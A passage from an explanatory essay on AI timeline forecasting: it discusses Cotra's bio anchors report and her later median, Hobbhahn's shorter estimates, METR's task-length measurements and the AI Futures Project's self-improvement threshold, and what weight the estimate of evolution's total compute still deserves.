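In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040. Hobbhahn already thought her report gave too little weight to early dates, and in December 2023 he added a note to *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* saying that his median was 2030 or earlier.

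Recent forecasts depend more on what AI systems can do. The research group METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete by how long those tasks take people. According to Alexander, the forecasting group AI Futures Project guessed that serious self-improvement would begin once models could handle tasks lasting between a few weeks and a few months. Neither the measurements nor the guess would change if evolution had used a thousand times more or less computation.

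The number may still have some indirect influence. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a 2023 survey in which Cotra's report was the second most common source that people deferred to for their AI timelines, after "inside view". Anyone who still uses her original probabilities is giving evolution a 10 percent weight, which somewhat raises their estimate of the chance that transformative AI takes until late this century or longer.

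Evolution's total compute is most useful to someone who expects current methods to stall. That person can't assume that the next approach will use compute as efficiently as language models do, and has few other upper bounds. But the dates of 2037 and 2040 would no longer apply, because they depend on algorithmic savings from the methods assumed to have stalled. Without those savings, the world's energy supply would rule out a search of 10^41 FLOP long before 2052.
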